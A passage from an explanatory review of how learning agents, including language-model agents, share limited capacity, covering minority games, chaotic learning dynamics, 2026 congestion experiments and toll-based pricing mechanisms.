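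*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the problem into the minority game. In each round, an odd number N of agents choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win. The agents know only which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each of the 2ᴹ possible histories. Each agent receives S strategies at random, keeps track of how often each would have won, and uses the one with the best record.

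The usual measure of waste is the variance of the number of agents on side A. Only the minority wins, so larger swings mean fewer winners. If 1,001 agents tossed coins, the variance would be a quarter of the number of agents, or about 250, and on average 488 of them would win, compared with a maximum of 500. An agent might use past results to do better than a coin toss, but whether the agents do better as a group depends on how many of them share a strategy.

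In Challet and Zhang's simulations with 1,001 agents, the fluctuations shrank as M rose from 6 to 8 and then 10. Only about 2ᴹ⁺¹ strategies differ substantially from one another. When M is 6, that is 128 strategies, so if each agent holds five, there are about 39 copies of each. Many agents therefore use the same strategy when it has a good record, which puts them in the majority. In this range, the variance is roughly proportional to N²/2ᴹ, so doubling the number of agents, N, quadruples it. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* calls this a maladaptive phase, in which no information available to the agents' strategies could help predict the next minority.

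When M is very large, agents rarely share a strategy, and the group does about as well as if they chose at random. The group does best at intermediate values of M, where the agents following one strategy roughly balance those following its opposite. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, agents beat random choice when 2ᴹ⁺¹ is close to NS, the total number of strategies they hold. For 1,001 agents with five strategies each, M is then about 11.

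With M at 5, Challet and Zhang found that agents generally won less often as their number of strategies, S, rose from 2 to 9, because they switched more often to strategies that had just done well but then did badly.

Challet and Zhang also tried replacing the worst agent at regular intervals with a copy of the best. The fluctuations fell if each copy had one strategy replaced at random, but if the copies were exact, the population filled up with near-identical agents and the fluctuations became enormous. Rewarding success therefore restores stability only if something keeps the strategies diverse. Youssefmir and Huberman needed a similar safeguard in their simulations, so they kept at least five agents on each strategy. This matters for AI agents because many of them may be copies of the same language model.

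### Learning in large steps

The agents in the Xerox model reconsider at different moments. Under multiplicative weights, the learning method described earlier, they usually all update in every round, so each of them acts on figures that are one round old. Large steps then have much the same effect as long delays. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed this for N small agents and two servers with delays proportional to load. If x is the share of the agents on the first server and b is its share at equilibrium, the share in the next round is

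x′ = x/[x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))].

The number a measures how strongly the whole population reacts. It is proportional to N and, for small steps, to the step size. Near equilibrium, each round multiplies any deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the deviation dies out only if

a < 2/[b(1 − b)].

For identical servers, the limit is 8. If each job adds half a millisecond to the delay on its server, and agents cut a server's weight by 1 per cent for every millisecond of delay, the even split is stable for up to about 796 jobs. With 1,200 jobs, the same step size is too large, so the share on each server alternates between 7 and 93 per cent, and the average delay is 74 per cent above the minimum.

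If the servers differ, the load first alternates between two values and then cycles through four as a rises. Chotibut and colleagues proved that cycles of length three, and therefore Li–Yorke chaos, always appear in this case once a is large enough.

Even then, the long-run average of x is exactly b. Each round changes ln(x/(1 − x)) by −a(x − b). This logarithm stays within fixed limits, so its changes must average out to zero, and x must average b. An operator who checked only the average load on each server would find nothing wrong. Delay, however, depends on how crowded a server is in each round. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average total delay, divided by the lowest possible, is

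1 + (variance of x)/[b(1 − b)].

The equilibrium here is also the optimum, so all of the extra delay comes from the fluctuations.

Smaller steps are a remedy, but the right size depends on the number of agents, N. Piliouras and colleagues point out that if delay rises with the pth power of load, a stable step must be proportional to 1/Nᵖ. When p is 4, doubling the number of agents means dividing the step by 16, and an individual agent may know neither N nor p. Steps that shrink over time eventually reduce regret, but this takes longer when the largest possible delay is higher, and that delay grows with the number of agents. If new agents keep arriving fast enough, the chaos never ends. When steps shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, a population that grows in proportion to √n is enough to sustain the chaos.

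Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Anuja Appavoo and others in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule. EXP3 did much better in the queueing simulations of Abel and colleagues, so an algorithm's good results in one setting are weak evidence of how well it will do in another.

Agents could also take turns. If a random half of them updated in each round, the population would react half as strongly and the limit on a would double. In the example, about 1,590 jobs could then share the servers stably, though each agent would take longer to respond to a real change.

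Differences in learning speed are less helpful than one might expect. Bielawski and colleagues (2025) gave each type of agent its own learning rate and proved that chaos still occurs when the agents adapt fast enough and the servers differ. The population's average choice again converges to equilibrium, although an individual agent's average may not. Let xᵢ be the probability that agents of type i choose the first server, and aᵢ the strength of their reaction. Their update rule implies that an equilibrium is stable if the population average of

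aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

is below 2. If all agents have the same xᵢ, only their average speed matters, so a mixture of fast and slow learners is no more stable than a uniform population with the same average. Specialisation makes a bigger difference. Suppose the servers are identical and every aᵢ is 12. If every agent chooses at random between them, the average is 3 and the load swings. If half the agents use the first server 90 per cent of the time and the rest use it 10 per cent of the time, the average is 1.08 and the load is stable. Agents with a strong preference barely respond to a small change in delay.

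*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) notes that chaos can also persist when agents adjust their learning rates over time. However, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, found that chaos can disappear if agents give less weight to older delays. Chaos can be harder to avoid in most other games, which lack the helpful structure of congestion games. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions. As the number of players grew, the range of settings in which learning settled down shrank to nothing.

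### When some agents learn faster

Agents that adapt at different speeds may also end up with different delays. The minority game gives a hint of this. When Challet and Zhang mixed agents with memories of one to ten rounds, those with longer memories won more often, although the advantage levelled off at about six rounds.

In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) studied learning speed by simulating 200 commuters, half starting from each of two places. Each commuter keeps an estimate of how long every route takes. After each trip, the commuter moves the estimate for that route towards the latest result by a fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. Commuters usually choose the route they estimate to be fastest but sometimes try another at random, less often as time goes on. The researchers ran each simulation for 10,000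 rounds and repeated it 40 times.

Their first network is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new link raises the total delay at equilibrium from 300 to 400. When everyone learned at the same rate, the total ended between these figures and neither group had a lasting advantage. The researchers then made one group learn up to five times as fast as the other, while keeping the average learning rate at 0.2. After the link opened, the faster-learning group had shorter journeys through to the end. The total delay was about the same as before, so measuring only overall efficiency would not have shown the difference.

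Michailidis and colleagues track efficiency over time with the price of learning, which they define as the expected total delay at a given moment divided by the lowest possible total delay. They applied it to a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro before the North–South line opened, after it opened, and with a further line that does not yet exist. The price of anarchy is 1 at all three stages, and at equilibrium each new line narrows the gap between the two groups' travel times. Someone who looked only at equilibrium would therefore recommend both lines without reservation.

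When commuters were learning, the price of learning at first rose well above 1. In the first two stages it eventually returned to 1, but this took thousands of rounds when learning rates were very unequal. After the North–South line opened, commuters from the west still had longer journeys than at equilibrium if those from the east learned faster. After the further line was added, the price of learning stayed permanently above 1 for some combinations of learning rates.

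These results come from simulations of one learning rule on two small networks, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. If it also occurs in computing, customers that can measure delays more often could gain the most from each new server. The operator would see this disparity only by comparing each customer's delays.

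## How do agents built on language models share limited capacity?

A learning rule such as multiplicative weights responds only to past delays. An agent built on a language model also reads its instructions and any message that comes with the delay figures, and it can reason about what the other agents will do. This could help it avoid crowded resources, but if many agents run on the same model, their reasoning may lead them all to the same choice. Several experiments in 2026 tested how such agents share capacity, and their results seem to conflict.

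### Fifty agents on two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 agents choose every day between two identical roads. A road that carries n of the N agents takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. The trip therefore takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all use the same road. If p is the share of agents on one road, the average travel time is

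p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

Jobs choosing between two identical servers would face the same problem. Each agent was a separate call to the model GPT-5.4 mini, with its optional reasoning step turned off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's road choices and travel times over the last five days, a traffic broadcast, and an instruction to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers compared four versions of the broadcast in ten 60-day runs each.

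| Broadcast | Average travel time (minutes) | Agents that changed roads each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 66% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 7% |

Agents that tossed coins would average 60.8 minutes, so none of the four groups did as well as chance.

Without a broadcast, the agents moved back and forth between the two roads as a crowd. In one run, 29 agents used one road on the second day and 21 used the other. All 29 then left the slower road while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. After that, nearly all the agents switched roads every day.

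The warning led to an equally bad result, but without the movement between roads. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on one road day after day and left the other almost empty. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because with 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent on the crowded road could cut its travel time from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 by switching alone. Rosenthal's theorem does not rule out such a state, because it describes agents that move whenever they would gain, which these agents did not do. All ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to day 100.

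The agents' stated reasons suggest why they avoided the empty road. In the run that the researchers analysed, 89 per cent of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Each agent stayed away because it expected the others to follow the tip, and since they all did this, the road stayed empty. Experience did little to correct the mistake. In similar runs with 20 agents, those that had a slow day switched the next day only 3 per cent of the time, while those that had taken the fast road almost always went back to the slow one. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its choice, but this pattern of switching is the opposite of what learning from delay would produce.

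Ezaki and colleagues also simulated agents that used a conventional learning rule in the same game. These agents averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast and 91 minutes when the previous day's travel times were broadcast, because the shared information led them to change their choices together. The same broadcast cut the language-model agents' average from 96 minutes to 71. A designer therefore cannot assume that information which destabilises one kind of agent will destabilise another.

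The agents responded immediately to a new message. When the researchers replaced the travel times with the tip and warning on day 31, no agent took the recommended road that day. When they made the opposite change, nearly all the agents switched to the empty road and filled it. Travel times fell over the following days and averaged 67 to 74 minutes on days 36 to 50.

### Warning only some of the agents

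The researchers gave the warning to some members of a 20-agent group and gave the rest the previous day's travel times. The warning was useful when only a minority received it.

| Agents warned, out of 20 | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

With 50 agents, travel time was lowest, at 63.5 minutes, when 12 of them were warned. A rough calculation explains this minimum. About 70 per cent of agents that see only the travel times choose the road that was less crowded yesterday, compared with only about 4 per cent of warned agents. If a share x of the agents is warned and each group behaves as it did alone, the share on that road is 0.70(1 − x) + 0.04x, which is one half when x is about 0.3. Actual groups were less evenly split than this predicts, partly because their choices varied from day to day. Still, the result supports Klein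 and colleagues' proposal to give agents different information.

Adding yesterday's travel times to the bare tip raised the average from 64 minutes to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip. Adding the same figures to the warning lowered the average from 95 to 86. The wording of the warning also affected the results. One paraphrase had the same effect as the original, but another produced an average of 83 minutes and much more switching.

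### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning on other models and with different amounts of reasoning. The table gives the average travel time in minutes over five runs.

| Model and setting | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 63.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
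| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92.4 | 89.5 |

The warning raised the average in every row but the last. Claude and Gemini agents already avoided the recommended road when they saw only the tip, so the warning could change their choices less. In a few runs, travel-time figures also seemed to affect these two models differently from GPT-5.4 mini. Their combined average was 73 minutes without a broadcast and 83 minutes with the figures.

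Reasoning reduced the damage from the warning in GPT-5.4 mini, but it made GPT-6 Luna perform worse. With its default level of reasoning, Luna crowded onto one road in all ten runs, with or without the warning. Luna apparently considered how other drivers would respond even when it wasn't warned. In one run where it was given only the tip, 88 per cent of its stated reasons referred to other drivers, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini in the original experiment.

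### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. These groups averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and warning. Both are about the same as the 62.0 minutes a group of this size would average by tossing coins. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

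People's habits varied more than the agents' did. Some people usually took the less crowded road and others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the game, so their choices partly cancelled out. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of days, but only 11 of 120 people did. The comparison is not exact, because only the agents were asked to think about how other drivers would react.

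A further 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. If 15 agents use one road and 5 people use the other, the agents take 80 minutes and the people take 40, which is close to what happened. An agent that switched to the people's road would have taken 44 minutes. The people did not need to know how many agents they faced, and most misjudged the number. In groups with 5 agents, they guessed on average that 63 per cent of the players were AI.

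The group average of 71 minutes is much better than the 96 of an all-agent group, but it combines two kinds of player with different results. In a real system, the longer times would fall on the clients whose agents kept choosing the busy server. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the mix of players affects a group, because the researchers first filled the groups that needed more people, so the mix was related to when people arrived. Still, every group with 15 agents was less evenly split than every group with 5 or 10.

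### A random baseline for a fixed capacity

On the two roads, each additional agent slows the others a little. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested agents under a sharper limit, using a version of the El Farol problem. In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit of a resource that can supply only one or two. An agent scores +1 if it makes a request and total requests stay within capacity, or if it holds back and they exceed capacity. Otherwise it scores −1. The agents know the capacity, the number of agents and how many requests were made in recent rounds. Each agent's goal is to maximise its own total score.

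The researchers compared these agents with a capacity-matching random baseline, in which each agent makes a request with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and two units, the probability is ½, so all 16 combinations of choices are equally likely. Four of them have three requests and one has four, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25 per cent. With three agents and one unit, the rate is 7/27, or 25.9 per cent. A lower probability would cause fewer overloads but leave more capacity unused.

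Language-model agents overloaded the four-agent system much more often, at a rate of 53.8 per cent for the smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) and 72.5 per cent for the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models may find similar patterns in the same short history and so act together.

The scoring rule explains part of the gap between the agents and the baseline. Suppose each of the other three agents requests capacity with probability p. A request then wins if at most one of the others makes one, and holding back wins only if all three request capacity. The two chances are equal when p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0, or p is about 0.65. If all four agents use this probability, no agent can gain by changing its own, and the system is overloaded 57 per cent of the time. The smaller models' 53.8 per cent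 is therefore close to the rate for selfish agents in this equilibrium.

In one equilibrium, three agents always make requests and one always holds back, so every round has an overload. If one of the three held back instead, the overload would end, but that agent would still lose. A high overload rate is bad for the operator, but in this game it does not show that the agents reasoned badly.

### Did the larger models really do worse?

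The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence. The study's 43 runs differed in the number of agents, the capacity, the model, the method of adding randomness and the personality the prompt assigned to each agent, often in several of these at once. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may have affected the comparison, and give no confidence intervals for the two rates.

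Personality alone could account for a gap of 19 percentage points. In runs with three agents, one unit of capacity and only larger models, the overload rate was 25 per cent when all the agents had a cautious personality. It was 70 per cent for contrarians, 81 per cent for agents told that patterns repeat and 89 per cent for optimists. The measured correlations between agents' choices were weak in all these groups. The optimists overloaded the system because each made a request in about nine rounds out of ten, not because they all acted on the same signals.

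Some of the statistics also seem inconsistent. For each of 154 agents, Mori and Johnson measured the share of all rounds in which the agent made a request during an overload, and they used this and other figures to sort the agents into three clusters. Nineteen of the 20 larger-model agents in four-agent runs fell into a cluster of 42 agents with an average share of 20.6 per cent. But with two units of capacity, a round is overloaded only if at least three of the four agents make a request, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent requires an average share of at least 54.4 per cent.

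The other agents in the cluster cannot make up the difference. Even if the twentieth agent had a 100 per cent share, the 19 in the cluster would average at least 52 per cent, and their shares would add up to more than the total for all 42. Either one of the figures is wrong or the figures come from different runs.

The models are also old. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo date from early 2024, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

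### Seven very small models

Johnson's experiment tests a different kind of sophistication. It uses the same scoring rule, with seven agents and a capacity of one to six units. The agents run on six different models, one of which is used for two agents. The models belong to the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families and have 124 million to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

These agents do not reason in words. Each model receives a string of digits showing how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and it assigns a probability to each possible next digit. Separate code adds up the probabilities of all totals within capacity to get q, the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

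d·q + (1 − d)(1 − q),

where d is its disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite.

| Level | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different models, with fixed dispositions |
| 4 | Different models, with adapting dispositions |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups with others of similar disposition |

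The results for levels 1 and 2 were calculated, and those for the other levels come from 20 simulations of 500 rounds at each capacity. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With a capacity of one, level 5 was overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent under the coin-flip formula. The ranking reversed when there was room for about half the agents. When there was room for more than about 60 per cent of the agents, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads.

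The best performer under scarcity thus does not use a language model's forecast. Its probability also depends on capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents know. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that knowing these two numbers helps than that intelligence does harm.

The results at high capacity were good because demand was low. At level 5, an average of only three or four agents tried to use the resource, even when there was room for five or six. This avoided overload but left capacity unused. With a capacity of five, agents that decided by coin flip would overload the resource 36 per cent of the time, but their average demand would equal its capacity. Comparing overload rates alone therefore favours agents that ask for too little.

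Scores can mislead in a similar way. Johnson reports that some level 5 agents won 84 per cent of rounds when the capacity was one. An agent that uses the resource wins only if there is no overload, which was the case less than 9 per cent of the time. Most of those wins must have come from holding back while others overloaded the system.

### Do more capable models congest more?

Johnson cites Mori and Johnson's results as evidence that larger models have the same problem, but neither experiment isolates the effect of capability. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) come closer in *Crowded at the Frontier* by giving the same prompt to two models from one family, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Eleven agents played the minority game, scoring +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. They saw which side had won in each of the last three rounds, along with their own choices and scores.

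Agents in all-Pro groups lost an average of 0.40 points per round, and agents in all-Flash-Lite groups lost 0.26. An average of about 3.3 of the 11 Pro agents won each round, compared with 4.1 Flash-Lite agents. Choosing by coin toss would also produce an average of 4.1 winners, and at most 5 agents can win. The variance of the difference in size between the two sides was 2.59 times the coin-toss level for Pro and about equal to it for Flash-Lite. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, but only the Pro agents' choices were noticeably correlated.

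The stronger model did have a small advantage when it was rare. A single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents scored 0.11 points per round more than they did, although this result was noisy. With two or three Pro agents the advantage was gone, and with six they did worse than the others by 0.33. Chong and colleagues explain this by supposing that the Flash-Lite agents lean slightly towards one side and the Pro agents lean more strongly towards the other. Let a and b be the sizes of these leans, each measured as the difference between an agent's probabilities of choosing the two sides. The two pulls balance when the Pro agents' share of the group is

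a/(a + b).

The Pro agents tend to be in the minority and win below this share, but they become the majority above it. The researchers estimated a at 0.08 and b at 0.47, which puts the balance at 14 per cent. The advantage disappeared at about 13 per cent, but the prediction has a wide margin of error. It is also unclear whether the Pro agents were responding to the others. Any six agents that follow the same rule will usually form the majority of a group of eleven, so the advantage could disappear even if the rule ignored everyone else.

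Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number, which it could have used to randomize its choices. This made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of the three mixed groups where similarity could be measured, but did not restore their advantage. Few choices followed the number. The experiment used only one to three runs of each type, with 50 rounds of data from each, so its results are tentative.

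Results from simpler games suggest the opposite. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play a single round without communicating, after telling each that the other ran the same model. On their scale, 0 is the result of the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all games. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently from each other. But scores showed no clear trend with size among the 11 open-weight models, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

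The same study included congestion games for two teams of two or three agents. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51, but most of the open models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark. With three options, even DeepSeek fell slightly below the benchmark. The researchers left Gemini and GPT out of the team games because of cost, so the study does not show whether their success in pairs would carry over to larger groups.

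Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they would gain by choosing differently. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment by Gonzalo Ballestero and others in which copies made the same choice 27 per cent of the time when the game rewarded different ones, compared with 4 per cent for people. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to spread out over several targets without communicating. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, they never succeeded, even when each had a public role as leader or follower. Asking agents to predict one another's choices helped. On the two roads, however, predictions about other drivers kept the agents together, apparently because each assumed that the others would reason differently from itself.

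Together, the experiments do not establish that more capable models cause more congestion. In the best-matched comparison, they did so in one model family, and reasoning had opposite effects on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. Being better at predicting others helps only if it leads agents to make different choices.

### When agents cooperate

The agents tested by Yao and colleagues appear to behave much better. They ran on Gemini Pro and divided a resource using the Kelly mechanism, in which each agent receives a share proportional to its bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. An agent that bids x against an opponent's y gains

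2x/(x + y) − x.

In the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5, so each receives half of the resource and has a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half but has a net gain of 0.9. Over repeated trials, the agents learned to lower their bids together and came close to the best joint result.

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only their gain in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total gain over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Their play became unstable if the prompt did not state the number of rounds. The clear cooperation in the bidding game occurred under a prompt that explained the benefit of low bids and advised agents to signal with a low bid, match an opponent that did the same and punish one that did not.

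The agents in this game used the whole resource whatever they bid and could not overload it, so cooperating through lower bids reduced their payments but not the load. The paper's other game is closer to congestion. Each agent chooses a quantity x and gains x(b − X), where X is the total quantity and b is the value of a unit before congestion. With two agents and b = 15, each uses 5 units at equilibrium and gains 25. In one run, the agents moved from there to 3.75 units each within five rounds, which cut the total by a quarter and raised each agent's gain to about 28.

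When the researchers made one agent take more than its share, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent cut back. Near the last round the agents became more selfish, since there was little or no future cooperation to protect. Cooperation also broke down suddenly if one agent valued the resource much more than the other did. In larger groups, agents cooperated when they could see each agent's action but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though their own payoffs depended only on that total and their own choice.

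| Experiment | What agents saw after each round | Best result for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ezaki and colleagues | Their own travel time and a shared message | Half on each road |
| Mori and Johnson | Total requests | Requests equal to capacity |
| Johnson | Total attempts | Attempts equal to capacity |
| Yao and colleagues | Each agent's action, or only the total | Everyone bids low or uses less |

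The biggest difference is what the agents had to do to succeed. In the games of Yao and colleagues, they all did well by making the same choice, so reasoning alike helped. On the two roads, and whenever a resource has room for only some of the agents, they have to make different choices, and similar reasoning hurts them. Sinishaw and colleagues found the same contrast in a single study, where some of the open models did well in games that reward matching choices but very badly in games that reward different ones.

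Feedback about individual actions also made cooperation easier. An agent with one visible opponent can tell whether that opponent cooperated and respond accordingly. When agents see only the group's total, they cannot tell who caused an overload, and one agent's restraint is hard to notice. Yao and colleagues reproduced this difference within one experiment by hiding individual actions, so the choice of model or game cannot fully explain it.

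The failures also have different causes. In Mori and Johnson's game, agents that pursue their own scores can overload the system in most rounds, so self-interest is enough to explain much of the congestion, but the warned agents on the two roads were not selfish enough. If a few of them had left the crowd to save themselves more than an hour, they would also have shortened the trip for everyone still in it.

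## Can prices make selfish agents use capacity well?

A price can give an agent a reason to consider the delay it causes others. Naor's toll did this for a single queue, and the same idea works when agents choose among several servers. But it requires agents that respond to their own incentives. The warned agents on the two roads barely did, so a toll might not have changed their choices.

### Charging for the delay that others bear

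If x jobs use a server with delay function d(x), their total delay is x·d(x). One more job raises this total by about

d(x) + x·d′(x),

where d′(x) is the slope of the delay function at that load. The first term is the new job's own delay, and the second is the delay it adds to the other jobs. The marginal-cost toll is equal to the second term. An agent that pays it bears the whole increase, so the cheapest server for the agent is also the one where its job adds least to the total.

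In the example of two servers and a thousand jobs, server A always takes 1 second, so an extra job there delays nobody and the toll is zero. Server B takes x/1000 seconds when it has x jobs, and a planner would give it 500. The toll on B is therefore 500 × 1/1000, or half a second's worth of money. With 500 jobs on each server, a job on B takes half a second and pays a toll worth another half, so its total cost equals that of a job on A. A job that moved from A to B would face a delay and toll worth 1.001 seconds in total, so it stays on A.

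The average delay falls from 1 second to 0.75, but as with Naor's toll, the agents gain only if the operator returns the money. Jobs on A still take a second, and agents who use B pay a toll worth the half second they save. The revenue is worth 250 seconds, so dividing it equally among the thousand agents gives each the equivalent of a quarter of a second. The refund does not affect anyone's choice of server as long as it is the same for users of both. The toll has to be in money or something else that the operator can pass on. If the operator instead delayed jobs on B by half a second, the jobs would divide between the servers in the same way, but each would take a second again.

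Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) show in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* that marginal-cost prices make the best outcome an equilibrium even if agents want different things. The result holds if x·d(x) is convex for every resource, meaning its slope never falls as load rises. A resource with a hard capacity limit needs a second price, which is zero unless load reaches the limit.

In one of their examples, 9 units of traffic choose between two destinations, such as two cloud services. With x units of traffic, the delay is 6x + 33 at the first and 4x at the second, and each agent values each destination at between 0 and 3. Without tolls, 0.5 units go to the first and 8.5 to the second. Tolls of 12 and 28 change the split to 2 and 7 and cut the total delay from 307 to 286. The agents that move are those at the second destination with the strongest preference for the first.

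### What the operator has to know

The operator in this example does not need to know what any particular agent wants. It can observe the load on each resource and charge x·d′(x), as long as it knows how steeply delay rises with load. To set a fixed toll, the operator must also work out the best load in advance and repeat the calculation when conditions change. Suppose an upgrade cuts server A's delay to 0.6 seconds. The right toll on B is then 0.3 seconds, which puts 300 jobs there and brings the average delay to 0.51 seconds. If the toll stays at 0.5 seconds, only 100 jobs use B and the average delay is 0.55 seconds, which is still better than the 0.6 seconds with no toll.

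A toll that follows the load has a different weakness, which is that it can destabilize agents that learn from the previous round's costs. When delay is proportional to load, the toll is as large as the delay, so it doubles the difference in cost between two unequally loaded servers, and these agents will react twice as strongly. In the earlier example of agents using multiplicative weights on two identical servers, the even split was stable for up to about 796 jobs. With a toll that changed every round, the limit would be about 398.

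A large network may have no single operator who knows all the delay functions. *Resource pricing and the evolution of congestion control* (Gibbens and Kelly, 1999) proposes that overloaded resources mark the packets passing through them and that senders pay a small fixed charge per mark. A sender can see from the marks where its traffic is causing congestion, and the charge gives it a reason to slow down.

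### When some jobs are more urgent

If agents value time differently, the operator has to set the toll in money, and it matters which jobs use the fast server as well as how many. Suppose 500 of the thousand jobs lose 3 cents per second of delay and the other 500 lose 1 cent. Under free choice, every job takes a second and the total cost is 2,000 cents. A planner who cannot tell the jobs apart might split them evenly at random, which would cost 1,500 cents. The best arrangement puts all the urgent jobs and no others on B, and costs 1,250 cents.

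A toll of 1 cent on B achieves this without anyone asking which jobs are urgent. With 500 jobs on B, using it saves half a second, which is worth 1.5 cents to an urgent job and 0.5 cents to a patient one. The marginal-cost toll is the delay that one more job adds for each job on the server, multiplied by the combined value of a second to all those jobs. Here it is 1.5 cents, although any toll between 0.5 and 1.5 cents would separate the jobs correctly.

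This sorting relies on agents having enough money to express how urgent their jobs are. An agent with an urgent job but no money behaves like one whose job can wait, so a toll can favour rich agents over those with the greatest need.

### Sharing in proportion to bids

An operator can also let the agents' own bids set the price, as in the Kelly mechanism described earlier, which divides capacity in proportion to bids. Frank Kelly proved in 1997 that this maximizes total value if agents take the price as fixed and the value each gets from a little more capacity (its marginal value) never rises as its share grows. Each agent then buys until its marginal value equals the price. All buyers pay the same price, so moving capacity from one to another would not raise the total. The operator does not need to know anyone's value function.

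Large bidders, however, will notice that their own bids raise the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, asked how much value is lost when agents take this into account. Let the total capacity be 1, and let U(s) be the value an agent gets from a share s. If the price is p, the agent's best bid satisfies

U′(s)·(1 − s) = p.

An agent that takes the price as fixed would have U′(s) = p. The extra factor means that an agent with half the capacity bids as if another unit were worth half its true value, while an agent with a hundredth of the capacity bids as if it were worth 1 per cent less than its true value.

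Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value at equilibrium is still at least three quarters of the maximum. They first show that the worst case occurs when each agent's value is proportional to its share. They replace each value function with a straight line through zero that has the same slope as the function at the equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same because it depends only on these slopes. The replacement lowers the maximum total value by no more than it lowers the total at equilibrium, so the ratio of the equilibrium total to the maximum cannot rise.

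Now scale the values so that the agent with the highest value gets 1 per unit, and let s be its share. A planner would give it everything, for a total of 1. In equilibrium, the price is 1 − s. Every other agent that receives capacity must value a unit at least as highly as the price, so the total value is at least

s + (1 − s)·(1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − s).

The product s(1 − s) is never more than 1/4, so the total is never less than 3/4.

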